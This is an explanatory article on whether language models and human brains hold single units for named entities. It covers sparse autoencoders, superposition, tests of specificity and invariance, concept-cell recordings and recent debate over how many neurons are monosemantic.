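# Sparse autoencoder features and single-concept units for people, places and organisations

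## What would count as a unit for a single concept

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A recurring question in the field is whether a network has internal parts that each stand for a single concept, in particular a named entity (one person, place, organisation or work with a proper name). Research on brains and language models suggests that it might. Neuroscientists have recorded concept cells, neurons in the human brain that fire for one person or place across different pictures and names. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found an element for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) uses the term "entity cells" for language-model neurons that are selective for one named entity.

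Whether any of these is "a unit for the bridge" depends on what the phrase means. A unit can be a neuron, which is built into the network, or a feature, which researchers extract afterwards with a second network, the sparse autoencoder. Either kind of unit consists of a number that varies with the input and a fixed list of numbers that it scales.

### From a token to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, a few thousand of them in a mid-sized model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") block, which works on each token separately. Each block computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running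 total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token that could come next. The numbers computed for a token at any point in this process are the model's activations for that token.

An MLP block consists of neurons, typically about four for each number in the residual stream. The usual account of what they do comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each neuron as a pattern to match (the key) with a vector attached (the value). The neuron multiplies each number in the residual stream by the corresponding input weight and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when the stream points the same way as the weights. An activation function turns the sum into the neuron's activation. The simplest one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron then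 multiplies its output weights by its activation and adds the result to the stream. The block's output is the sum of these contributions plus a constant, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out.

So a neuron detects one thing and adds another, and the two can differ. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared input and output weights in 12 language models. Many neurons in the early-middle layers add roughly the direction they detect, while neurons in later layers tend more towards removing it. A neuron can also detect one concept and add a related one, such as detecting Ireland and adding Dublin. In recent models, neurons have two sets of input weights, and a neuron's activation is roughly the product of how well the input matches each set. The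 activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. Anyone who calls a neuron "the Dublin neuron" therefore has to say whether they mean its input or its output, and with which sign.

### Concepts as directions

A concept is a direction if its presence adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write this as a sum in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If two concepts are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activations are x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the concepts' directions. As a concept's strength increases, the vector it adds gets longer but keeps the same direction.

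A single neuron is a special case of a direction, one in which only one number is nonzero. Elhage and colleagues argue that training somewhat favours lining concepts up with neurons inside an MLP block, because the activation function acts on each number separately. This doesn't apply to the residual stream, where one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. It therefore makes much more sense to ask what the 400th neuron of an MLP block stands for than to ask the same of the 400th number in the residual stream.

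It is unsettled how far the linear picture holds. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak version, that some concepts are directions, from a strong one, that all of them are. The weak version has good support, but the strong one is false for at least some models. The field also has no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last, while granting that it is slightly circular. The lack of an agreed definition is less of a problem for named entities than for most concepts, since people already agree on what the Golden Gate Bridge is, though the boundaries of the network's concept may differ from theirs.

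Many neurons do not match a single concept. One neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours in a plane. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2), three arrows 120 degrees apart, so two numbers represent three colours. This can be ambiguous, because a dark red of strength ⅓ and a salmon made of full red, two-thirds green and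 two-thirds blue both land on (⅓, 0). But if no more than two of the three colours ever occur together, each point has only one meaning. The general condition is sparsity, meaning that few of the many concepts are present at any one time. Named entities easily meet this condition because any given one, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, is mentioned in almost no text.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

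Real networks have far more dimensions than a plane. A space of d dimensions holds only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Overlap is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If n vectors share d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). This bound never rises above 1/√d, so the minimum is small when d is large. In 4,096 dimensions, 1/√d is 1/64, or about 0.016.

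When one concept is present, it also produces small readings along every direction that overlaps with its own. This is called interference, and it adds up as more concepts become active. A network can remove it with a small negative offset followed by ReLU, which sets faint readings to zero, provided that not too many concepts are active together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many can be active in a simplified model where each concept is either on or off. If n concepts have well-spread directions in d dimensions, the method works for every combination of up to about √d concepts, and for almost all random combinations of up to about d/log n. For 4,096 dimensions and a million concepts, these limits are 64 and roughly 300, ignoring constants. A faint response to the wrong landmark is therefore expected under superposition, so it is weak evidence that a network confuses the two landmarks.

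Superposition probably does not fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for the first context, the model predicts that context's token correctly and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. After several attempts to train language models whose neurons each represented one thing, the same researchers concluded that the approach was not viable.

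### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions that do not line up with neurons, researchers need a way to recover those directions from the activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network trained on a very large sample of a model's activations. The version of Templeton and colleagues takes as input x, the activations for one token. The researcher chooses how many features the SAE will have, usually many times more than there are numbers in x. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

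The encoder computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the pattern the feature matches against the activations, and aᵢ is the bias, a single number. A negative bias acts as a threshold, so weak matches give exactly zero.

The decoder rebuilds the activations from whichever features fired:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant vector, and Σᵢ means "add up over all features". The result x̂ approximates x.

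Training adjusts eᵢ, aᵢ, dᵢ and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over the sample:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything if there were no penalty. Too heavy a penalty makes it lose information. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ stops the SAE from escaping the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, which would leave its accuracy unchanged. Later designs mostly change the encoder. TopK SAEs, for instance, keep only a set number of the strongest features for each token.

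Part of a model's representation of a concept can be missing from an SAE's features, because the features don't capture everything in the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how much the unexplained variance can matter. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

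The training procedure uses no labels for concepts such as bridges or people. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by describing what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. The training also doesn't use the model's subsequent output. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage because, if changing a feature changes the output in the way expected from its label, that is independent evidence for the label.

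### Five tests

The literature has no single standard for when a feature's label is right. Bricken and colleagues checked, among other things, whether a feature fires only in the context its label describes, whether it fires reliably there, and whether it affects the output. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores a feature and its description on four separate scales. For named entities, five tests cover most of what one would want to check.

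| Test | Question | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | When the unit fires, is the concept present? | Share of firing tokens that concern the concept |
| Sensitivity | When the concept is present, does the unit fire? | Share of relevant texts that fire the unit |
| Invariance | Does the unit fire for the same concept under other names, spellings, languages or images? | Sensitivity for each form separately |
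| Causal effect | Does changing the unit change the output about the concept? | Output before and after silencing or boosting the unit |
| Exclusivity | Is it the only unit that does this job? | Search for other units that fire, or have effects, in the same cases |

A feature for Arabic script in the small model of Bricken and colleagues passes some tests but not others. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active, so its specificity depends on the threshold. The feature passes the causal test, since the model predicts Arabic text less well without it. But it misses some occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fires in exactly those places, so it is neither fully sensitive nor exclusive. The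 same dictionary has only one feature for DNA sequences, so a concept is not always split between features.

Specificity is the easiest of the five to check, because we can read the texts that fire a unit. Checking sensitivity requires texts that ought to fire it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that fire a feature, and counted how many fired it. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor texts did not explain the failures, since human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to fire a feature indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine examples. So most features with a clear meaning are also fairly reliable. However, the sample excludes features with fewer than 15 examples in 2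 million tokens, which probably rules out features for all but the most famous names.

A test of this kind also cannot establish invariance. If a feature fires only on the English spelling of a name, texts modelled on its examples will mostly contain that spelling, and the feature will score well. Distinguishing words from entities is crucial here because entities can share a name and also have several names. "Lincoln" can mean a president, a make of car or the capital of Nebraska, and the president is also called "Honest Abe". A unit that fires on every "Lincoln" but never on "Honest Abe" detects the word rather than the president. To find this out, researchers have to choose deliberately which variants to test.

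What fires a feature can also differ from what the feature makes the model output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well the tokens that fire it match the tokens it promotes, and an output score, for how much boosting it raises the probability of the promoted tokens. A feature in layer 8 of the model Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but an output score of almost zero. Boosting it a little has no effect, while boosting it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it produces fluent sentences about hair. Features rarely score high on both. Those in early layers mostly track the input and those in late layers mostly drive the output, so someone who picks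 a unit only by what fires it may well pick one that has little effect on the output.

Results for neurons are no better. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested neuron descriptions written by a language model in both ways, and reports low accuracy on firing and little or no evidence of causal effect. Some failures like these come from the description rather than the unit. Puri and colleagues show a feature that fires for the idiom "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". New sentences about belts do not make it fire, although it fires quite consistently for the idiom.

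Exclusivity is the hardest of the five criteria to establish, because it requires that nothing else in the network represent the concept. A single counterexample disproves it, and counterexamples are common. *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits one dictionary to four language models, lists six features from a sample of eight rarely active ones, and two of those six detect "United". The two may respond to different uses of the word, in which case they are not duplicates. Finding no second unit does not prove exclusivity, because the concept may also be represented in another layer or in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

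### Three senses of entanglement

A unit that falls short on these tests often does so because it overlaps with a related concept. For example, the bridge's unit also fires for the city, or boosting it makes the model bring up the city. Such overlap is generally called entanglement, which has three measurable senses.

- **Overlap in firing:** the unit for X fires on texts about Y.
- **Overlap in direction:** the vectors for X and Y have a cosine similarity well above zero.
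- **Overlap in effect:** changing X changes the model's output about Y.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, with (1, 0) as its direction for San Francisco and (0.6, 0.8) as its direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of 0.01 or 0.02, so a value of 0.6 would mean that the model had learned a connection between the bridge and the city.

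Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. In the notation of *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), this is h′ = h + λv, where h is the activations, v the direction and λ the strength. If a researcher steers with the bridge's direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), at strength λ = 10, the activations shift by (6, 8). This moves them 6 units along the direction for San Francisco, even though the researcher did not steer with the unit for the city.

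Whether the output about San Francisco changes depends on what the later layers detect. A later neuron with input weights (1, 0) receives the full 6. One with input weights (1, −0.75) receives 6 − 6 = 0, even though it responds at full strength to the city alone. The same arithmetic applies inside an SAE, where the pattern a feature matches can differ from the direction it adds. A San Francisco feature with the pattern (1, −0.75) and the direction (1, 0) does not activate on a text purely about the bridge, but its direction still overlaps the bridge's by 0.6. A low score in one sense of entanglement therefore does not guarantee a low score in the other two.

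A possible remedy is to steer with only the part of the bridge's direction that is perpendicular to the city's. Here that part points along (0, 1). Adding it leaves the city reading unchanged, but each unit raises the bridge reading by only 0.8, so the same increase of 10 now takes 12.5 units. More units are needed as the two directions get closer, and at a cosine similarity of 0.95 it would take about 32. The calculation also doesn't show what the remaining direction represents. With San Francisco removed, it may represent only a long red suspension bridge, not the Golden Gate Bridge in particular.

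## Recordings of single neurons in human brains and artificial networks

The idea that one cell might represent one person predates any recording of such a cell. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, trace it to two neuroscientists of the 1960s. Jerome Lettvin imagined "grandmother cells" that fire at the sight of someone familiar, such as one's grandmother. At almost the same time, Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells, or groups of cells, high in the brain's processing hierarchy that respond to complex objects.

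A strict grandmother cell would be specific, firing only for the grandmother, and exclusive, with no other cell doing the same job. Recordings from human brains have found cells that come surprisingly close to being this specific, but they also provide strong evidence against exclusivity.

### Concept cells

Researchers can record single cells in people only when a patient needs electrodes for medical reasons, usually because of epilepsy. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in these patients to find where the seizures start. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) describe the recording method in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. Thin wires extend from the electrode's tip into the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important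 for memory. Each wire picks up electrical pulses from several cells, so software sorts the pulses by shape to tell the cells apart. Without this step, the responses of cells that rarely fire are easy to miss. On one wire, the cell that responded to the Taj Mahal produced about 1% of the 17,439 pulses recorded in 16 minutes.

The patients stay in hospital for days or weeks, which leaves time for experiments. In a screening session of roughly half an hour, a laptop shows about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and the patient's own friends and relatives. Each picture appears six times, for one second. If a cell responds to one of the pictures, the researchers come back a few hours later with more pictures of the same person or place.

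Quian Quiroga and colleagues published the first results of this kind in 2005. Their best-known cell fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for a drawing of her and for her written name. The pictures of one person differed in pose, clothes and background, so the cells were probably not responding to a shared visual detail. In a later experiment, cells like these also fired when a synthetic voice spoke the person's name. Researchers came to call them concept cells.

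Their activity also follows what the patient recognises, even when the picture stays the same. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment with blends of two familiar faces, such as Whoopi Goldberg and Bob Marley. A cell that fired for Goldberg responded strongly when the patient took the blend for Goldberg, but not when the patient took it for Marley. Rey and colleagues report that researchers can tell from such cells which person a patient is looking at, but usually not which picture of that person. The evidence for invariance is stronger for these cells than for most units in artificial networks.

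Not every selective cell is invariant, though. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 1,415 units in 17 patients who learned a short picture story in the evening and recalled it the next morning. A "unit" is either a single cell or a cluster of pulses that the software could not fully separate, and nearly half were clusters. Of the 339 units that responded to at least one picture, the researchers set aside 25 that responded to several, which left 314 selective units. Only 86 of these (27%) also responded to the written name of what the picture showed.

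| Region | Selective units | Also responded to the written name |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 (43%) |
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 (32%) |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 (12%) |

So most units that seemed to represent a person or object failed the first check of invariance. Written names are a demanding check, since a cell could respond to every photograph of a person without responding to the name. But a study that used only pictures would have counted all 314 as representing a person or object.

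The recordings also don't establish what the cells do. In *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga (2014) note that patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe still recognise faces they knew before the damage, although they have severe trouble remembering events. Recognising Aniston therefore doesn't seem to require an Aniston cell in this region. Researchers usually propose that concept cells help to form and retrieve memories about her.

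### Responses to associated people

The Aniston cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, who acted with Aniston in the television series *Friends*, but not for pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, then her husband. The cell had been silent for all 80 other pictures in the original test, so the response to Kudrow must have been to a picture outside that set. Kubska and Kamiński conclude that the cell probably represented the series. That is plausible, but a response to one co-star is weak evidence. A more direct test would use pictures of the rest of the cast and of Aniston in roles unrelated to *Friends*.

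Researchers have found similar pairs in other patients. One cell fired for both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, another for the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and a cell for Oprah Winfrey also responded to Whoopi Goldberg. Four weeks before Prince William and Kate Middleton's wedding, when the couple was constantly in the news, Rey and colleagues recorded a cell that fired for both of them. The patient would usually associate the second person or place with the first.

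One cell fired for both the Sydney Opera House and a Baha'i temple in India. When asked, the patient could not tell the two buildings apart. The cell was therefore responding to what the experimenters counted as two concepts but the patient saw as one.

A cell can also form a new association within one session. In an experiment that Kubska and Kamiński recount, researchers found one picture that made a cell fire and one that did not. They then showed the patient composites of the two, for instance a photograph of Aniston edited to place her in front of the Eiffel Tower. After several viewings, the cell fired when the patient saw the tower by itself. The concepts a cell responds to therefore depend partly on what the patient has recently seen together.

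Another possible reading of these pairs is that the cell stands for Aniston alone, and a picture of Kudrow makes the patient think of Aniston. Concept cells do fire for thoughts. Niediek and colleagues found that cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the seconds before the next picture of the story appeared, while the patient was recalling it without seeing it. Bausch and colleagues (2021) studied 61 concept neurons in 12 patients who compared pictures. More than half of the neurons also responded, after a delay, to pictures of other things, but only when the task required a comparison with the neuron's own concept. Two concepts can therefore activate the same cell even if it stands for only one of them. The delay helps to distinguish the two cases, because a cell that also represents Kudrow should respond to her about as fast as it does to Aniston.

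### What a hundred pictures can establish

In 2008 Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that the medial temporal lobe uses a sparse code, in which few cells respond to any one thing, rather than a code with one cell per person. The simplest argument against one cell per person is that researchers find concept cells at all. Niediek and colleagues recorded 1,415 units, tested on at most 150 pictures per session, and 339 of them responded. The region has about a billion neurons, so if each concept had a single cell, the chance of recording even one cell for a picture in the set would have been about one in 5,000 (1,415 × 150 ÷ 1,000,000,000).

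Each concept must therefore have many cells. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate of up to a million cells per concept, with each cell taking part in 50 to 150 concepts. They treat both numbers as upper bounds because the screening pictures show things that matter to the patient, which have more cells than average, and because a short session is most likely to miss cells that respond to very few things. With 100 pictures, the lowest measurable response rate above zero is 1%.

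These estimates are compatible with the impression that most responsive cells fire for only one picture, because a test with 100 pictures can miss most of the concepts a cell responds to. Suppose that someone can recognise 20,000 people and things and that a cell fires for 100 of them. If the person is shown pictures of 100 of the 20,000, chosen at random, the cell has a 61% chance of not firing, a 30% chance of firing for exactly one picture and a 9% chance of firing for more. So in 77% of the tests in which it fires, it appears to respond to a single concept, even though it responds to 100. Real screening sets are not random, which can make the problem worse. If the 100 concepts are related to each other and the set includes only one actor from each television series, the test cannot reveal that the cell fires for the rest of the cast.

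Niediek and colleagues note that any of their unresponsive units might have been a concept cell for something they did not show. The recordings therefore don't establish how many concepts have cells or how many concepts a typical cell responds to. They do show that some cells respond to a person across pictures, writing and speech, and to almost nothing else in the test.

### People in CLIP, attributes in language models

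Many of these limits do not apply to artificial networks. Researchers can record every neuron on millions of inputs, as often as they like, and can silence a neuron to see what changes.

The closest parallel to concept cells came from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) examined the part of CLIP that processes images. One neuron fired for photographs of spiders, images of the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Others responded to particular famous people in photographs, drawings and images of their written names, much as the Halle Berry cell did.

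The researchers studied the neuron for Donald Trump most closely, collecting several hundred images that activated it to different degrees and labelling them by hand. Trump himself produced the strongest activations. Political associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon produced weaker ones, as did campaign symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The neuron therefore looks specific to Trump only when a high threshold excludes these weaker activations. A reader who sees only the images that activate it most would not learn that it also responds to his associates. Researchers could easily miss the same gradation in brain recordings, because they count a response only if it clearly exceeds the cell's background activity.

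Responding to names and pictures alike also had a drawback in CLIP. When the researchers stuck a paper label that read "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod. A unit that fires for a person's written name will fire when that name appears on a poster, even if the person is not in the scene.

For language models, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) introduced a more systematic search in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Their method, sparse probing, starts from texts with labels, such as whether a passage is in French. A simple classifier then has to predict the label from the activations of no more than k neurons:

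present if w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ + c > 0

Here z₁ to zₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and training sets the weights w and the constant c. With k = 1, the classifier is a threshold on one neuron. If it does nearly as well as a classifier with many neurons, the network may have a neuron dedicated to that property. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the information is spread across several neurons.

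The researchers applied this to more than 100 properties in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found both patterns. Early layers tended to represent word combinations such as "social security" with several neurons, each of which also fired for many unrelated combinations. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as the language of a text.

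The probes for people targeted attributes, such as occupation or whether the person was alive, rather than individuals. A neuron that separates athletes from politicians fires for thousands of names. Success with k = 1 shows only that a neuron distinguishes the two groups of texts in the test, so it may also respond to things that neither group contains. The probes also leave the model unchanged, unlike the silencing experiments behind the "entity cells" of *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*.

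### The cat-and-car neuron, reconsidered

By 2023 most researchers in the field regarded dedicated neurons, like those in middle layers, as exceptions. Their standard example of a typical neuron was the cat-and-car neuron in the vision model InceptionV1. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had worked on InceptionV1 and CLIP, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and other researchers had misread that neuron and most other neurons.

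On his account, cat faces and car fronts share a V shape, and several predictions of this claim hold. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces to the list, and reports that rounded shapes reduce the neuron's activation. These responses are better evidence than a label that fits only the original images, since a neuron with two arbitrary meanings would not be expected to respond to flames. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they have in common.

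This resembles the case of the patient who could not tell the opera house from the temple. In both cases, an observer counted two things that the system treated as one. But researchers cannot ask a network which things it treats as the same, so they have to work it out by testing more inputs. They can get this wrong, because an imaginative person can find something in common between almost any two things. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then explains that Italy produces all of them. Such a description is credible only if the neuron also fires for Italian goods that nobody had tested before, and does not fire for similar goods from other countries.

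Cammarata's general explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then adds related ones during training. One neuron in a language model began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the essay at length in a newsletter, reproduces a second example, a neuron that fired mainly for "pr" but also for Base64 strings (text encoded as apparently random characters) and some Bengali. These also turned out to be "pr" words when decoded or translated. Anyone who could not read Base64 or Bengali would have classed the neuron as polysemantic.

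If this is the usual pattern, superposition is not what makes most neurons look like mixtures. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already warned against equating the two, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis and adds that sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even without it. Their success therefore does not show that superposition is present.

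### How many neurons have one meaning?

GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on could interpret only 1.7% of them. In the essay, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model, he counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity separately and calls them "poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond more weakly to something related. About 7% combine two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

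The sample of 500 is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But 1.7% and 70% measure different things, and Mowshowitz warns against reading the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote an explanation for each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activations. The 1.7% are the 5,203 neurons for which the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance. The new audit assesses whether a neuron has one main meaning.

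These standards can give very different results for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on one token in 5,000, always in a passage about Jennifer Aniston, and at strength 0.5 on one token in five, with no pattern that anyone can find.

- All of its strongest activations concern Aniston.
- The label "Aniston" explains about a third of the variance in its activations.
- Aniston accounts for 2% of its total activation.
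- Of the tokens on which it fires, 0.1% concern Aniston.

Someone who reads the top examples will call this a neuron with one meaning. It fails the 2023 criterion, and it barely counts as an Aniston neuron by the last two measures. None of these judgments is wrong, but which of them matters depends on whether the weak activations affect the model's output, and a list of examples cannot show that.

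According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that an inventory of neurons would be enough, because even if every neuron had a clear meaning, two that fire together could stand for something that neither label covers. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and has announced a technical companion paper. Until the criteria are public, the 90% is best read as the share of poles for which an informed reader can name a central theme.

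*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) gives a rather different impression of a closely related model, Qwen3.8-27B. It maps the model's roughly 1.1 million neurons by how much each contributes to topics, languages and abstract patterns such as the tipping point. Very few neurons contribute to only one of these. To remove the tipping point from the model's answers, Nordfors had to silence a set of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total. The model then no longer identified the pattern in a text about collapsing ecosystems, although it still recognised the subject as ecology. Silencing at least as many random neurons, or the set for another pattern, left the answers unchanged.

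The two findings are compatible if most neurons have a main function and also make many small contributions elsewhere, as the made-up Aniston neuron does. But they lead to different expectations about how separable concepts are. If Nordfors is right that the set matters more than the single neuron, removing the neuron labelled with a concept may not remove the concept, even if every neuron has a clear label. The paper does not describe how the neurons in the experiment were assigned to their sets. Silencing so many of them did more than remove one pattern, since in the ecology example the model also generated a statement that the text was nonsense. The experiment concerns broad patterns and topics, and representing a person may take far fewer neurons.

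There is also evidence that individual neurons don't capture every feature, even in InceptionV1, the model where the argument began. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers, where earlier work had found neurons that detect curves at various angles, with gaps between them. The SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled gaps, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Cammarata could be right that most neurons are legible, even if the network also uses directions that no single neuron matches. Templeton and colleagues rated the SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet as easier to interpret than its neurons.

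### One main job and a named person

The audit counts the neurons that have a concept, so it doesn't measure how many named entities have a neuron of their own. Wikipedia has millions of articles about particular people, places and organisations, whereas GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, many of which respond to grammar, spelling and other things unrelated to names. If each neuron represented exactly one concept, most named entities would have no neuron of their own. A high share of clean neurons would make this shortage worse, because a clean neuron cannot represent several unrelated people.

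The model would then have to represent most people through combinations of neurons. It could pick out a minor racing driver, for instance, by the joint activity of neurons for Italy, motor sport and the 1970s. GPT-2 XL has plenty of combinations available, with about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and Nanda's point about pairs therefore applies directly to entities. Even if every neuron involved had an accurate label, no label would mention the driver. Silencing any one of these neurons would also affect how the model represents thousands of other people.

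Famous people are better candidates for a neuron of their own, and the offshoots matter most for them. Cammarata proposes to treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with grouped meanings. By that rule, a neuron that fires strongly for Aniston and weakly for Kudrow has one main meaning. So does CLIP's Trump neuron, with Pence as an offshoot. This is a reasonable way to describe how neurons develop, but it counts a neuron as clean even when it responds to more than one person, and anyone who wants to tell people apart needs to detect that overlap. The 90% figure would be the same even if every neuron for a person also fired for that person's colleagues.

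The V-shape example also raises the possibility that the central concept is neither of the things the neuron was named after. A neuron labelled "Aniston" may respond to the cast of *Friends*, to American sitcoms of the 1990s or to actresses who are often in the gossip pages. Most texts about Aniston fit all three readings, so more examples of her will not show which is right. Texts about Kudrow, about other sitcoms and about Aniston's films would. For such cases, Cammarata suggests trying to describe the neuron without using groups of nouns. That helps with shapes and poses, but a particular person is hard to describe without a name, and such a description will usually fit someone else too.

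## What the features found for people, places and organisations respond to

A network with too few neurons to give each person their own may instead represent people as directions, which a sparse autoencoder may be able to find. The founding survey of such features is Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, countries, cities, scientists and politicians. They tested the bridge feature in several ways but hardly tested the features for people, and they reported very few features for organisations.

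### Three dictionaries for one layer

The three SAEs have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and all take their input from the residual stream halfway through the model. The researchers chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. A concept that several earlier layers compute in pieces may also appear there as a whole. The researchers chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The SAEs cannot capture anything that later layers add to a concept.

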